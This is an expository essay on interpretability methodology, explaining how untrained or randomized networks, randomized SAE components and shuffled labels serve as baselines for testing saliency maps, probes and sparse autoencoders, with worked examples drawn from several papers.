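Suppose a researcher finds a structure in all of 20 trained networks and none of 20 untrained ones. She has good evidence that training produced it, but she hasn't shown that a network without it would have a higher loss, because training can also produce optimizer artifacts.

The two-weight network can illustrate this too. Suppose the target is 2.5 or 3.5 at random instead of always 3. The best output is still 3, but the error never disappears, so every step slightly shrinks the difference between w₁² and w₂². With the same step size, the difference halves about every 27,000 steps. Eventually both weights are close to 1.73, the square root of 3. If she trained many such networks for long enough, she would find nearly equal weights in all of them, but seldom in untrained networks. Weights of 10 and 0.3 would fit the data just as well, because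 the loss only requires a product of 3, so the near-equality comes from the training method.

Removing a structure from a trained network is another test that can mislead. Setting w₁ to zero makes the output zero and raises the loss sharply. This shows that the network depends on w₁, but not that w₁ has to be 1.73. In a larger network, other units may have come to depend on a structure that a differently trained network could do without.

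A more direct test is to train new networks that can't form the structure and see whether they reach the same loss. In the example, she could hold w₁ at 10 and train only w₂. The loss would fall just as far, so equal weights aren't necessary. If networks without the structure consistently do worse, that is stronger evidence that reaching the loss requires it. But gradient descent might just have trouble finding an alternative that exists, so she should try other training methods before drawing that conclusion.

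One can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a structure as unimportant because it is equally common in trained and untrained networks. Random weights can provide useful structure from the start, and training may preserve it because losing it would raise the loss, much as purifying selection preserves a gene that already works. Removing such a structure could greatly increase the loss, even though training did not make it more common.

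## Untrained networks as baselines for saliency maps and probes

If an analysis gives the same result for trained and untrained networks, that result isn't evidence of what the trained network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied this reasoning to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly most influenced a network's answer.

For a photo that a network labels as a bird, a saliency map might highlight the beak and leave the sky dark. There is usually no correct map to compare it with, because nobody knows which pixels the network relied on. People tend to find the map convincing anyway, because they would look at the beak too. Adebayo and colleagues checked whether such maps depended on the network's weights at all.

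### Randomizing the weights layer by layer

Their main test has four steps:

1. Calculate a saliency map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random values, and recalculate the map.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until every layer is random.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

They ran the test on Inception v3, a large photo classifier, in 17 stages, and on small networks that classify handwritten digits and items of clothing. The simplest map shows the gradient, the slope of the label's score with respect to each pixel. Several other methods modify the gradient. Guided backpropagation does so at the network's ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass on positive inputs unchanged.

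| Method | What the map shows | Effect of randomizing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the label's score with respect to each pixel | Large change |
| GradCAM | Activations in a late layer, weighted by their gradients | Large change |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Almost none |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Almost none |
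| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Gradient, or an average of gradients, multiplied by the pixel's value | The object stays visible, but positive and negative values are scrambled |

The last row shows how much the conclusion can depend on the measure of similarity. Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps from before and after randomization stayed similar when they ignored the signs of the values, but that the rank correlation between the maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized when they kept the signs.

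Guided backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no network. Adebayo and colleagues used a tiny untrained network to show how saliency maps can come to resemble edges. The network slides a 3 × 3 filter of random weights across an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The slope of its output l with respect to a pixel x is

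∂l/∂x = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₉w₉

Each of the nine terms corresponds to one filter position that includes the pixel. In each term, w is the weight that falls on the pixel, and a is 1 if the ReLU at that position is on and 0 if it's off. In an evenly lit area, the nine ReLUs are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same value. Near an edge, some are on and others off, so the values change. The edges in this map come from the image and the architecture alone. Adebayo and colleagues tentatively suggested that the same principle applies to deeper networks.

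"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" includes a test on networks that had memorized more than 95% of their shuffled training labels. Their gradient maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

If a map stays the same when the weights are random, it can't show what the network learned or why it made a mistake. If the map does change, that is only weak evidence that it explains the network. For example, a program could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and fill the map with static. Its maps would change completely whenever the weights did, but they wouldn't explain anything.

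### Disputes about the test

The static is more than a curiosity. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that noise gets excellent scores on SSIM, one of the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. SSIM compares small patches of two maps, A and B, and one of the terms it multiplies together is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

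Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 0.05 and C is 0.0009, the term is about 0.5 for patches with a correlation of 0.5 and about 0.01 for unrelated patches. Low similarity counts as success in this test, so a noisy method looks better than a clean one. Gradients in ReLU networks tend to resemble noise, which may be partly why they did so well.

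Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should often stay partly the same after randomization. If a pixel doesn't affect the output of the lower layers, it can't affect the upper layers, whatever weights those upper layers have. Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a layer produces one activation of 10 and another of 0.1, and the next layer's weights are drawn at random from the same bell curve centred on zero. The first activation will have the larger effect 99.4% of the time. In networks with skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged, the output may hardly change, so an accurate map should hardly change either. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its scores for 1,000 labels still correlated with the original scores.

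Binder and colleagues offer these arguments to explain why the randomization test disagrees with another test. That test replaces patches of an image with a blurred copy and checks whether the network's prediction depends most on the patches that the map highlights. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient in the blurring test, but ranked below it in the randomization test. The blurring test has its own weakness, because the network never trained on partly blurred images, but the disagreement is still a good reason not to rank methods by either test alone.

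Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute the similarity between trained and untrained networks' saliency maps to the images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so both networks may respond mainly to the digit. Their maps would then look alike even if the method described both networks correctly. To test this, Yona and Greenfeld made pairs of photos, such as an espresso next to a baboon, in which only one photo determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photos for an untrained network but only the relevant one after training.

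This result refutes the claim that guided backpropagation always ignores the weights. It is less helpful for networks trained on ordinary photos of single objects, because the trained and untrained maps still look alike and a researcher can't tell which reflects learning. Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation should depend on the model, but they worry that a careful version of the test is too easy to pass to distinguish good methods from bad ones.

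Whether a saliency method passes the test also depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), the same method failed on one of the object detectors compared. A failure is therefore evidence about the method as applied to a particular network and task.

Recent uses of the test also show how much the measures can disagree. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier that produces its own explanatory maps. After full randomization, the maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, which suggests almost no change. But the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by only 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, two unrelated maps whose values range evenly from 0.8 to 1.2 have a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

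*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that the SplitLRP method had a rank correlation of about 1.00 after randomization, but an SSIM of 0.45 to 0.56. That experiment randomized just the last three layers, so by Binder and colleagues' argument the stable ranking may be correct. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticisms and reports similarity after randomizing every layer.

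### Probes on untrained networks

Researchers use probes to find out what information a network's activations contain. If a probe can predict each word's part of speech from a language model's activations, they may conclude that the model has learned some grammar. They usually compare the probe's accuracy with that of guessing, or of always choosing the most common answer.

According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Alexis Conneau and colleagues (2018) and John Hewitt and Christopher Manning (2019) found that probes could recover linguistic information from randomized networks with surprisingly high accuracy.

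Much of this accuracy comes from the identity of the words. A language model first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. In an untrained model these numbers are random, but each token still has its own list. The random layers that follow mix the numbers without erasing the differences between tokens, partly because each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing the input. A probe can therefore often identify the token and learn its usual part of speech from the labelled examples.

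Suppose that 80% of the words in a text only ever have one part of speech, and that the rest have their most common one 70% of the time. A probe that has seen every word before could give each word its most common tag and be right 94% of the time, without using context. Always answering "noun" might be right 25% of the time. The probe learned these tags from its own training examples, so its lead over that baseline isn't strong evidence that the network has learned grammar.

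### A Monte Carlo test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photos of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photos, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *Dead Salmons* uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis finds an explanation in a system that contains no relevant mechanism.

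Correcting for multiple tests gets rid of the salmon's emotions. It wouldn't get rid of the probe's 94%, because an untrained network's activations really do contain information about the words. More data would only make the result more significant. The remedy in *Dead Salmons* is to change the comparison:

1. Choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy on new examples, and calculate it for the trained network.
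2. Make B null networks, for instance by reinitializing all the weights at random B times.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on each null network, including training a new probe.
4. Calculate the p-value:

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

If B is 100 and three null networks do at least as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, p is 1/101, or 0.0099. The extra 1 counts the trained network itself. If it were also random, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so p would be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. This holds for any B, but p can't be lower than 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 with 20 null networks.

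The paper's claim that no dead salmons can remain after this test is a little too strong, since up to 5% of random networks would still pass at the 0.05 threshold. Testing several layers adds more chances for a false positive. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers, and dividing the threshold by 12 to correct for this gives 0.0042. A p-value that low requires at least 239 null networks, so 100 are not enough. Alternatively, a researcher could run a single test that compares the best layer of the trained network with the best layer of each null network.

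### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

The researchers tried the test on three tasks, with 100 null networks for each:

| What the probe predicts | Trained network | What the null randomizes | Layers distinguishable from the null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | All weights | None |
| Part of speech | BERT | All weights | Middle layers only |
| Latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia-160m, a small language model | Everything after the embeddings | Final layers |

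For sentiment, they averaged the activations over each of 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained BERT did much better than chance, but none was distinguishable from the randomized copies. The average in an untrained network still depends on how often words such as "terrible" occur, and counting such words predicts the sentiment of film reviews fairly well.

The result is weak evidence that BERT had learned nothing about sentiment. The gap between trained and untrained networks widened in the later layers, and a larger sample might have made it significant. Harder examples would also help, such as "not bad, good" and "not good, bad", which a probe that can only count words can't distinguish because they contain the same words.

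For parts of speech, the researchers state that the layers that failed the test still contain the information. Much of it is already in the token embeddings and remains after the random layers. Training adds only the difference between the trained and untrained scores, which was far smaller than the difference between the trained score and the majority baseline.

The places experiment used a different null. The researchers kept Pythia's trained embeddings and randomized only the blocks of layers above them. They measured the probe's success by R², the share of variation in the coordinates that it could predict. With this null, R² was about 0.45 at the embeddings and fell to about 0.38 after the last random block. The final trained layers did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations. The researchers concluded that the model eventually learns to encode space beyond what its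 embeddings contain.

Beating this null is not quite enough for that conclusion. If the trained blocks passed the embeddings along unchanged, R² would stay at 0.45 and still beat 0.38. The trained blocks might therefore only be preserving spatial information that the random blocks damage. To show that the trained blocks add something, their R² must also exceed 0.45. The difference of 25 standard deviations doesn't show this, because it is relative to the spread among random networks. If that spread is only 0.002, a gap of 0.05 in R² is 25 standard deviations.

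The choice of null also determines what counts as learned. Training produced the embeddings, so randomizing them too would have counted their 0.45 as an effect of training. The researchers kept them, which limited the comparison to what the blocks contribute.

### A matched reference is not a permutation null

Researchers can also test a probe by shuffling the labels, which gives a permutation null. If the labels have nothing to do with the activations, every shuffled order is as likely as the real one, so the real score should look like one of the shuffled scores, which centre on chance. An untrained network still receives the real inputs with the real labels, so there is no reason to expect a probe trained on its activations to score at chance.

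Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, gives a clear example. Language models that have learned only computer code can predict activity in the brains of people reading or listening to English, which might suggest that code teaches them something abstract about language. Parra trained 25 copies of a small language model, GPT-2 small, five on simple English stories and 20 on four kinds of code. He then fitted a regression to predict brain responses from each model's activations, and did the same with three copies that he never trained. The scores are correlations between predicted and actual responses, averaged over the model's layers:

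| Brain data | Untrained | Trained on code | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira-243 (reading sentences) | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Tuckute2024 (reading sentences) | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Blank2014 (listening to stories) | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Fedorenko2016 (reading word by word) | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

In the Tuckute2024 data, which cover 1,000 sentences, the untrained models reach a correlation of 0.274 because they already have a tokenizer, information about word order and a fitted regression. A correlation of 0.266 is below that baseline but would probably exceed the results of any number of random shuffles, so a researcher who compared it only with shuffles might credit the code. Parra calls the untrained models a matched reference and says that "they are not a chance level".

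A baseline also needs enough untrained models to detect a difference. On the two sentence-reading datasets, every model trained on English beat every untrained model, but with only three untrained models, neither difference was significant after correction for 12 tests (p = 0.145 for both). The differences between English and code, which compared five models with 20, were significant at p < 0.001. If Parra had applied the Monte Carlo formula to a single trained model, the p-value could not have been below 0.25 with only three untrained models.

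A score close to the reference also doesn't show that training did little. The activations of the models trained on machine code varied along only about three effective dimensions, compared with 62 to 83 in the untrained models. Training had drastically reorganized the activations without changing the models' brain scores much.

The null hypothesis of a random-weight test is that the network came straight from the random initializer, which is already known to be false for a trained network. A permutation test, by contrast, addresses an open question, whether the labels and activations are related. Like strict neutrality, the random-weight null is a useful starting point for calculation that few people believe. The size of the difference between the trained and random networks is therefore usually more informative than the p-value, and Parra recommends interpreting brain scores as increments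 over a matched reference.

### Whether to make such nulls a standard

*Dead Salmons* proposes that researchers who test a claim about a network's internals should report at least one explicit null, along with the claim's uncertainty and scope. One reason it gives is that these nulls require little compute. Probing a reinitialized network doesn't require retraining it, and some nulls take a single run of the model or less.

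Some researchers would rather have better methods than more statistics. According to the paper, however, many of the improved methods, such as probes with limited capacity, are statistical remedies introduced one at a time. A new method could also find explanations in random networks, and the simplest way to check is to run it on some.

Others judge an explanation by whether it is useful. If a probe reliably detects personal data in a model's activations, its users may not care whether an untrained model would have worked as well. They are right for that purpose, since what matters is the probe's accuracy on new data. They would need that comparison only to claim that the model had learned to represent personal data, or that the probe worked because of something the model had learned. The proposal also exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

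Researchers could easily meet a requirement to report a null with a badly chosen one. One option on the paper's list is to rotate the activations at random, which mixes the units together but preserves the distances between examples. This is a reasonable null for the claim that a single unit represents a concept. It would be useless for an ordinary linear probe, which can learn just as well from the rotated activations, so the trained network could never beat the null. Full reinitialization has the opposite problem when the claim is about one layer, because the trained network could beat the null due to a difference in any part of the network. The paper recommends that researchers report which null they chose, since each one tests a different claim.

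Even a well-chosen null is an easy test to pass, as the researchers acknowledge. In one of their examples, two internal units, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Either unit alone is enough to reproduce the network's behaviour. An explanation based on A alone and one based on B alone could both easily beat a random network, and that comparison gives no reason to prefer one. Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the network output 1, which the explanation based on B alone fails to predict. The same intervention on B rules out the explanation based on A alone, leaving the one that includes both units.

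Saliency researchers use the randomization test. *GeoXplain* (2026) applies it to Aurora, a weather model, and reports that the maps collapsed once the layer-by-layer randomization reached the model's input layers. The paper treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient to show that a map is scientifically valid, as does *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist.

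We can't tell from these examples how many studies skip the test. *Dead Salmons* argues from individual failures and gives no figure for how often probing or attribution studies report a null. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, say that most work on circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, examines a single model and often a single checkpoint. This is their judgement, made without a count, and it concerns comparisons between trained models. Measuring how often studies skip the test would require a survey that samples papers whether or not they mention a null and records which comparison each one used to support its main claim.

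## Untrained networks as baselines for sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find the property that a researcher trained it to find, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a network's activations into thousands of components that researchers then try to interpret. Many of these components are easy to describe, and researchers have often taken this as evidence that the SAE found concepts the network had learned. To judge that evidence, they need to know how many easily described components an SAE would find in an untrained network.

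### How an SAE works

Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. The directions overlap, but this causes little interference if only a few features are active at once.

An SAE tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns the network's activations x into a much longer list z, whose entries are the latents:

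z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

The function f sets most of the latents to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up one direction for each active latent, in proportion to how active it is:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Gradient descent adjusts the weights of the encoder and decoder to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes active latents. A TopK SAE drops the second term and keeps the k largest latents for each input. The weights of the network under study stay fixed throughout.

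Researchers usually measure reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 if x̂ always equals x and 0 if x̂ is no closer to x than the average activation is.

### How researchers score explanations

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, too many to label by hand, so researchers automate the work:

1. Collect the passages of text on which a latent is most active.
2. Ask a language model to write a short explanation of what activates it.
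3. Give a language model this explanation and a new set of passages, and ask it to predict where the latent fires.
4. Score the predictions.

In one version, called fuzzing, some passages have marks around the tokens on which the latent fired and others have marks around the wrong tokens. The language model has to tell them apart. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen correct passage higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, and guessing gives a score of 0.5.

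A high score means the explanation predicts when the latent fires. The procedure doesn't check whether the network uses the latent or whether training produced it. A latent that fires only on the word "papers" should score very well.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, tested whether these scores depend on the network's training. Transformers are the architecture behind most language models, and the team used five from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained separate SAEs on several versions of each:

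| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained values | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | Trained | Random, as above |
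| Noise control | New random numbers every time a token occurs | Trained |

Each TopK SAE had 64 times as many latents as the layer had activations, and 32 latents could be active at once. The SAEs trained on 100 million tokens of text. Heap and colleagues picked 100 latents at random from each SAE and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write and test explanations of them.

The fuzzing scores were similar for the trained network and all three random versions, and much lower for the noise control. The trained and random networks were also closer to each other than to the control on explained variance and other reconstruction measures. Another standard measure is how much a network's loss rises when reconstructions replace its activations, but it was not useful for this comparison because a random network's loss is very high with or without the replacement.

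With 100 latents per SAE, a small advantage for training could have gone unnoticed. If the standard deviation of scores across latents is 0.15, a difference of less than about 0.04 between two SAEs could easily be due to chance. But the pattern recurred across model sizes and layers, so a large and consistent advantage is unlikely. In the later layers of the largest model, the trained network's scores seemed to decline.

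The result also held for SAEs with 16 to 128 times as many latents as activations, and for some trained on a billion tokens. Heap and colleagues then made a deliberately poor SAE for the one-billion-parameter model, with only twice as many latents as activations and four latents active at once. Its explained variance was clearly lower, but its interpretability scores were about the same. The scores are therefore insensitive to both the quality of the SAE and the training of the network.

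### Why random networks have interpretable latents

Token identity survives the random layers and probably explains much of this, as it did for probes. The noise control, which removes the consistent link between a token and its embedding, scored poorly. Sparse structure can also survive the random layers. If the activations are a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, plus some noise, then multiplying them by any weight matrix W gives (WD)z plus altered noise. This is still a sum of a few directions, which another SAE could be trained to look for.

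Random networks may also create sparse structure of their own. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on superposed data and on Gaussian noise, before and after passing each through a small random network. Before the network, the SAEs could reconstruct the superposed data with far fewer active latents than the noise, but afterwards the difference was much smaller. They did not settle whether preserved or newly created structure matters more in random transformers.

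### The measure that separated them

Heap and colleagues suspected that latents from random networks mostly responded to single tokens. For each latent, they calculated the share pᵢ of its activity that fell on each token i in its top passages, and then the entropy of these shares:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activity is spread evenly over eight different tokens has an entropy of 3.

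In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, while in random networks it tended to stay low. But high entropy alone doesn't mean that a latent represents something abstract, because latents in the noise control had high entropy in every layer and fired on many tokens with nothing in common. The trained networks stood out for having some latents with both high entropy and a high interpretability score, meaning that they fired on a range of tokens that still fit a single explanation. In the random networks, latents that fired on more tokens generally had worse scores.

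Explanations of latents can be misleading. In layer 20 of the re-randomized version of the largest model, one latent's top passages mentioned Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. The latent was firing on the token "Stark", but the language model described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Single examples from trained networks need the same caution. A latent in layer 8 of the trained version supposedly represented economic concepts and business, but all three of its top passages contained the token "Development".

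*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, the version revised for ICLR 2026, limits its criticism to the metrics, which it calls "useful but insufficient proxies". The first version had suggested more broadly that SAEs provide limited insight into what a network has learned to compute. The revision is fairer, because the entropy results show that the SAEs had captured a difference that the average scores did not reflect.

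### Which random weights to use

The step-0 weights and the re-randomized weights are both random, but comparing the trained network with each tests a different claim. The trained network started from the step-0 weights, so a difference between the two shows that training had some effect, though perhaps only on the size of the weights. The re-randomized weights have the same norms as the trained ones, so weight size can't explain a difference between them.

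The size of the weights can matter a great deal in a transformer, because each layer adds its output to a running total that starts with the token's embedding. Suppose the embedding has length 1 and each of 12 layers adds a vector of length 0.1 in a random direction. The final total has a cosine similarity of about 0.94 with the embedding. If larger weights make each layer add a vector of length 1, the similarity drops to about 0.28. An SAE would receive very different activations in the two cases, even though neither network has learned anything.

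Heap and colleagues found that on several measures the norm-matched networks resembled the trained ones more than the step 0 networks did, most clearly in the total activity of the latents in larger models. They suspect that the size of the weights is responsible. A researcher who compared the trained networks only with step 0 might have attributed that part of the difference to learned features. But the size of the weights is also a result of training, so norm-matched weights would be the wrong null for testing whether training changed anything at all.

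Keeping the trained embeddings narrows the question again, as in the Pythia experiment on places.

### Earlier results that favoured trained networks

Heap and colleagues also discuss two earlier comparisons in which trained networks scored clearly better than random ones. Bricken and colleagues (2023) studied one-layer transformers, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024) studied models trained on chess.

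The chess result is fairly easy to reconcile with the Pythia results. Researchers know where the pieces are at every point in a game, so they can check whether a latent fires when, for example, there is a knight on f3. Whether a knight is there depends on the whole sequence of moves, and a random network that preserved only the latest move would have little information about most of the board.

The one-layer result is more puzzling, because a single layer is less able than a deep network to build abstract features. Differences in method may explain the disagreement. Bricken and colleagues used SAEs with the penalty on active latents instead of TopK, and their study predates fuzzing. Scoring one set of networks with both methods would test this explanation.

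### Randomizing the SAE instead of the network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomized part of the SAE. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder's directions are random and never change, but the encoder trains normally.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
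- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights are random and never change, so training affects only the decoder and the threshold at which each latent fires.

They trained these on two language models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens of text. Each Gemma SAE had 73,728 latents.

Besides explained variance and interpretability, they used two tests of usefulness. In sparse probing, the researcher finds the latent whose activity best separates two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and trains a probe on that latent alone. Causal editing swaps latents between two inputs, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answers about other attributes, such as the language spoken in Paris. The score averages the edit's success at changing the country and at preserving the other attributes.

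*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which appeared at the 2026 ICML conference, summarizes the results as 0.87 for the restricted SAEs against 0.90 for ordinary ones on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. These figures don't all belong to the same restricted SAE, as the results for layer 12 of Gemma show:

| | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
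|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. Choosing the best baseline separately for each test makes the match look closer than it is. Across all layers, models and baselines, ordinary SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. These tests used only three training runs per SAE, so some real differences may have gone undetected.

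The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has a perpendicular component of 0.6 (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), which training can point in any perpendicular direction. The decoder direction could therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of having a similarity of 0.8 or more with any starting direction. This rules out a close match but not a useful partial one. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which leaves a free component of 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.69, but probing and editing scores fell only to 0.64 and 0.68.

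The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner null, and in layer 12 it was much worse at editing. In layer 19, nearly every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51. An edit that changed nothing would presumably score about 0.5, because it would fail completely on the target and succeed completely on everything else. The test could hardly separate good SAEs from bad ones in that layer, so these scores aren't strong evidence that learned directions are useless.

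The interpretability result is more persuasive. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. The restricted SAEs had latents for words expressing kindness and for terms related to measurement. A random direction can pick out related passages if the trained network gives those passages similar activations. So this null shows that a high score doesn't require the SAE to have learned its directions, but the network may still have learned the similarity between the passages. Heap and colleagues' nulls test what training the network contributes. A latent for "Stark" can appear in an untrained network, while a latent for kindness might need a trained network but only a partly trained SAE.

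### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and set its sparsity to match the data.

When all the features were equally common, three of the four kinds of SAE had an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. One of them matched 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to find the features.

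In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four kinds explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Missing a rare feature barely affects the average reconstruction error, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the features that generated the data. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to real language models, where its restricted versions were again competitive with the ordinary one.

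### Noisy metrics and better ones

A score can fail to separate an SAE from its baseline because the score is too noisy or too coarse. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) reran common tests on the same SAE with different random seeds to calculate how large a difference between two single runs must be to be reliable. The threshold was 0.016 for interpretability and 0.035 for probing with one latent. By these thresholds, the interpretability gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is small but real, and the probing gap between 0.69 and 0.72 might be noise. The thresholds are only a rough guide here, because they come from a different SAE and don't include the variation from retraining.

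Chanin also compared test scores with the recovery of known features in artificial data. Single-latent probing had a rank correlation of 0.70 with recovery for the features that the SAEs were large enough to learn, so it measures something relevant. But when the probe could use 16 latents, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, even though the average similarity between learned directions and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across SAEs. Two other tests in the standard collection were worse, because at some settings the scores fell as the SAE trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better.

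Other measures do separate trained SAEs from random ones. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) studied SAEs for image models. For each attribute that people had labelled in a set of photos, such as a bird's striped belly, they found up to three latents that fired on the photos with that attribute. Larger SAEs have more matches by chance, so to compare SAEs of different sizes, they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size from each SAE's score.

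They then edited photos to change one attribute at a time, for example from a solid belly to a striped one, and calculated

score = average change in latents for the added attribute − average change in latents for the removed attribute

If the "striped" latents switched on in 40% of the edited photos and the "solid" latents switched off in 30%, the score would be 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7. The score was close to zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations. Of three older measures, one was nearly the same for trained and random SAEs, another differed between them on only one of two datasets, and the third was higher for an untrained SAE than for trained ones.

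The image-editing test checks what happens when an attribute changes, so a latent that merely tends to accompany the attribute should fail. But a completely untrained SAE is an easy baseline to beat, because neither its encoder nor its decoder has adapted to the activations. Klotz and colleagues didn't include an SAE with a frozen decoder and a trained encoder in this comparison. If such an SAE also scored near zero, that would be much better evidence that the test depends on learned directions.

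## Shuffled labels and control tasks

Randomizing a network's weights removes the effects of training. Shuffling the labels leaves training in place and removes the relationship that the network was supposed to learn. Researchers shuffle labels at three different stages, which test different claims:

| What the researcher shuffles | What she trains afterwards | What a better result with the real labels shows |
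|---|---|---|
| The network's training labels | The whole network | The result depends on the real relationship between inputs and labels |
| A probe's labels, usually with one random label per word | Only the probe | The real labels are easier to predict from the activations than arbitrary ones |
| The labels in a significance test, many times over | Only the probe, once per shuffle | The labels and the activations are associated |

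### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories, after replacing all 50,000 training labels with random ones. An Inception network still reached 100% accuracy on its training photos, but its accuracy on new photos was 9.78%, no better than guessing. The same network trained on the real labels reached 85.75% on new photos. On ImageNet, which has over a million training photos in 1,000 categories, training accuracy with random labels was 95.20%. The team did not adjust the training settings for the random labels, and training took only moderately longer.

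Neural networks have been trained to fit random labels, so high training accuracy is not evidence that a network found a real pattern. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the networks should have failed to fit these labels if training could only reach fairly simple functions, which had been one explanation for why networks do well on new data.

Networks trained on shuffled labels are still under selection, because the loss rewards memorization. Guessing among ten categories gives an average loss of 2.30 (the natural logarithm of 10), and a network that confidently memorizes every label brings this close to zero, just as it would with real labels. Recording 50,000 random labels takes about 166,000 bits, and a network that reproduces them all has to store that information in its weights.

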